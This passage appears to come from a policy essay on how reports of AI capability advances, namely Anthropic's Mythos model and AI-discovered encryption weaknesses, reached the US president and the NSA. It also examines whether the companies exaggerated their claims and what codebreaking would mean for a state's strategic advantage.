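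The two companies confirmed their involvement on Saturday, December 5, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot determine how quickly they reported them.

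### Two routes to the president

| | Mythos | Flaws in encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the news | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| Senior officials or agencies involved early | Vance and Bessent | The NSA and CAISI |
| Who could check it | The UK institute, and companies with access to the model | The NSA, and perhaps its British partner |
| When the public heard | The day of Anthropic's announcement | Months after the private talks began |
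| Visible response | Trump's order, eight weeks later | The NSA's reported request for a pause, then its public warning |

No public source gives the date on which Trump heard about either advance. News of Mythos took at most eight weeks to reach him, the time between Anthropic's announcement and the June order, and most of that time was spent arguing about the order. Wiles was involved within ten days, so Trump could have known by mid-April.

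There is even less evidence about how news of the encryption flaws reached the White House. On December 5 the White House reposted the companies' statement with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential." Trump had announced no measure of his own by then. VandeHei thinks that the NSA's secret work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced Trump's decision to put Clayton in charge of the force on October 4, because the director oversees the intelligence agencies. If so, Trump acted on something close to this news two months before the public heard it. Anthropic's pause also dates from October, which is consistent with VandeHei's view. But VandeHei is giving his own judgment and quotes nobody who was present, and Trump already trusted Clayton for other reasons.

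News of Mythos reached the president's circle through people who could judge its political and financial consequences. The news about encryption went to specialists, and the NSA now has unusual control over what happens to it. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to examine the best models and handle an encryption crisis. He also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several models. The NSA is considering rules that would require AI researchers to hold government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and would give the agency the first look at any major finding.

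Such rules would help keep dangerous results from China, but they would also leave fewer people able to tell a president that the NSA is mistaken. A source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has an interest in learning of a weakness before anyone fixes it.

### Did the companies exaggerate?

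AI companies have financial reasons both to exaggerate how powerful their models are and to avoid frightening governments. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public soon, in what could be record offerings, and a model that alarms the NSA sounds valuable to investors. But the companies also had to persuade governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous, and a frightened government can delay a release or restrict sales, as Lutnick did in June.

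Their conduct over encryption also doesn't look like advertising. They kept quiet for months and issued their December statement only after newspapers had linked them to the NSA's warning. They are hurrying to replace the encryption on their own systems by mid-2027, rather than several years from now. The NSA also asked the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up a difficult migration, which it is unlikely to have done just to make an AI company look good.

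The British confirmation adds less than it seems to. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and when reporters asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred them to the NSA. The confirmation is a second check if British experts examined the mathematics themselves, but it adds little if they relied on the NSA's analysis. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which may be better evidence, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones.

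Outsiders had more evidence to examine in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two earlier findings, neither of which affected systems in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that some findings are much easier to check than others. Anyone can test a complete attack that takes a few hours by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys, but experts have to study the argument if a finding only makes a very long attack somewhat shorter. A computer can check a formal proof, but people still have to make sure it proves the right theorem. Only people whom the companies or the government trust can check the December findings in any of these ways.

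The agencies also confirmed a narrower claim than the one that frightened officials, which was the companies' forecast that more computing power could plausibly let them break the encryption in general use. Whitehouse vouched only for a discovery already made. The forecast may well be right, but nobody has publicly vouched for it.

A confirmed finding can still make a company's other predictions more believable. Suppose a president thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of its warnings proving correct, or a promoter, with only 40% proving correct. He should give its next warning a 65% chance of being correct. If an agency confirms that warning, the chance that the company is careful rises to 69% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4)), and the chance that its next warning is correct rises to about 75%. That increase is reasonable if both warnings are about cryptography, but it should be smaller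 if the next one is about AGI, because skill at finding flaws in mathematics doesn't make a company good at judging the balance of power between states.

### Concrete dangers and abstract ones

In August 2025 Sacks dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off. Eight months later he told his listeners to take Mythos seriously, because he could follow each step from better programming to a working attack. This concrete danger changed his opinion of the threat, but he still opposed new rules.

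The administration similarly would not slow AI in general but was willing to stop a small, well-defined part of it. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump rejected it. Within weeks, according to Reuters, Anthropic had paused one line of research at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide who may do such work and "who sees what when."

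This doesn't prove that officials respond to concreteness itself. Stopping one kind of research is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing a whole industry. The remedy for weak encryption already existed, and the operators of national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Both warnings also reached an agency whose job was to protect something specific. No agency has the job of protecting the country from a rival's AGI, and nobody has a tested remedy to recommend. Cases where officials ignored companies' warnings would help to separate these explanations, but such cases leave few traces.

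Codebreaking bears on whether AI could be decisive, because a state that could secretly read its rivals' military and diplomatic messages would have a very large advantage. After December, a president has a concrete example of how AI might help provide that advantage. It would shrink as rivals changed their encryption, but the new encryption would not protect messages they had already sent. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

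Keeping such a lead would be difficult. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math," because foreign AI companies would continue research that Americans had stopped. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories kept working on the same problems during the pause, the NSA's attempt to protect America's lead may have reduced it by about two-thirds.
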